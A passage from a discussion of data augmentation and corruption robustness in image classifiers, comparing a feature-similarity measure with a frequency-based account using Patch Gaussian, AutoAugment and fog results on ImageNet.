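All three methods did worse on the new corruptions, as predicted, though all still did better than default augmentation. Performance fell most for Patch Gaussian, the narrowest of them. On ImageNet, it reduced the error rate by almost nine points on the original corruptions but by only one on the new ones. Networks whose robustness came mainly from other methods, such as larger training sets or different architectures, showed no consistent drop, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

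This is stronger evidence than a correlation on a familiar benchmark, but it supports a different claim from the frequency account. Similarity is better at predicting where an augmentation will help than where it will do harm. For example, Patch Gaussian raised errors from 42.9% to 59.5% on a corruption that misaligns the colour channels. A large distance alone doesn't show whether an augmentation will cause such a loss or have no effect. The Gaussian formula can show this, but only to someone who already knows the network's weights and which features the corruption changes.

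The similarity measure also fails in some cases. AutoAugment's distance from fog did not predict its error rate on fog. On the new benchmark, every augmentation greatly reduced errors on one kind of noise despite a large measured distance from that noise, perhaps because dark specks score as very different from bright ones.

The two approaches could be compared on fog, where the frequency account's prediction was wrong. Fog noise has the same average strength as fog at every frequency, yet training on it reduced accuracy under fog. If fog noise and fog are far apart in Mintun and colleagues' feature space, that would explain why the training didn't help, but not why accuracy fell by 28 points at the highest severity.
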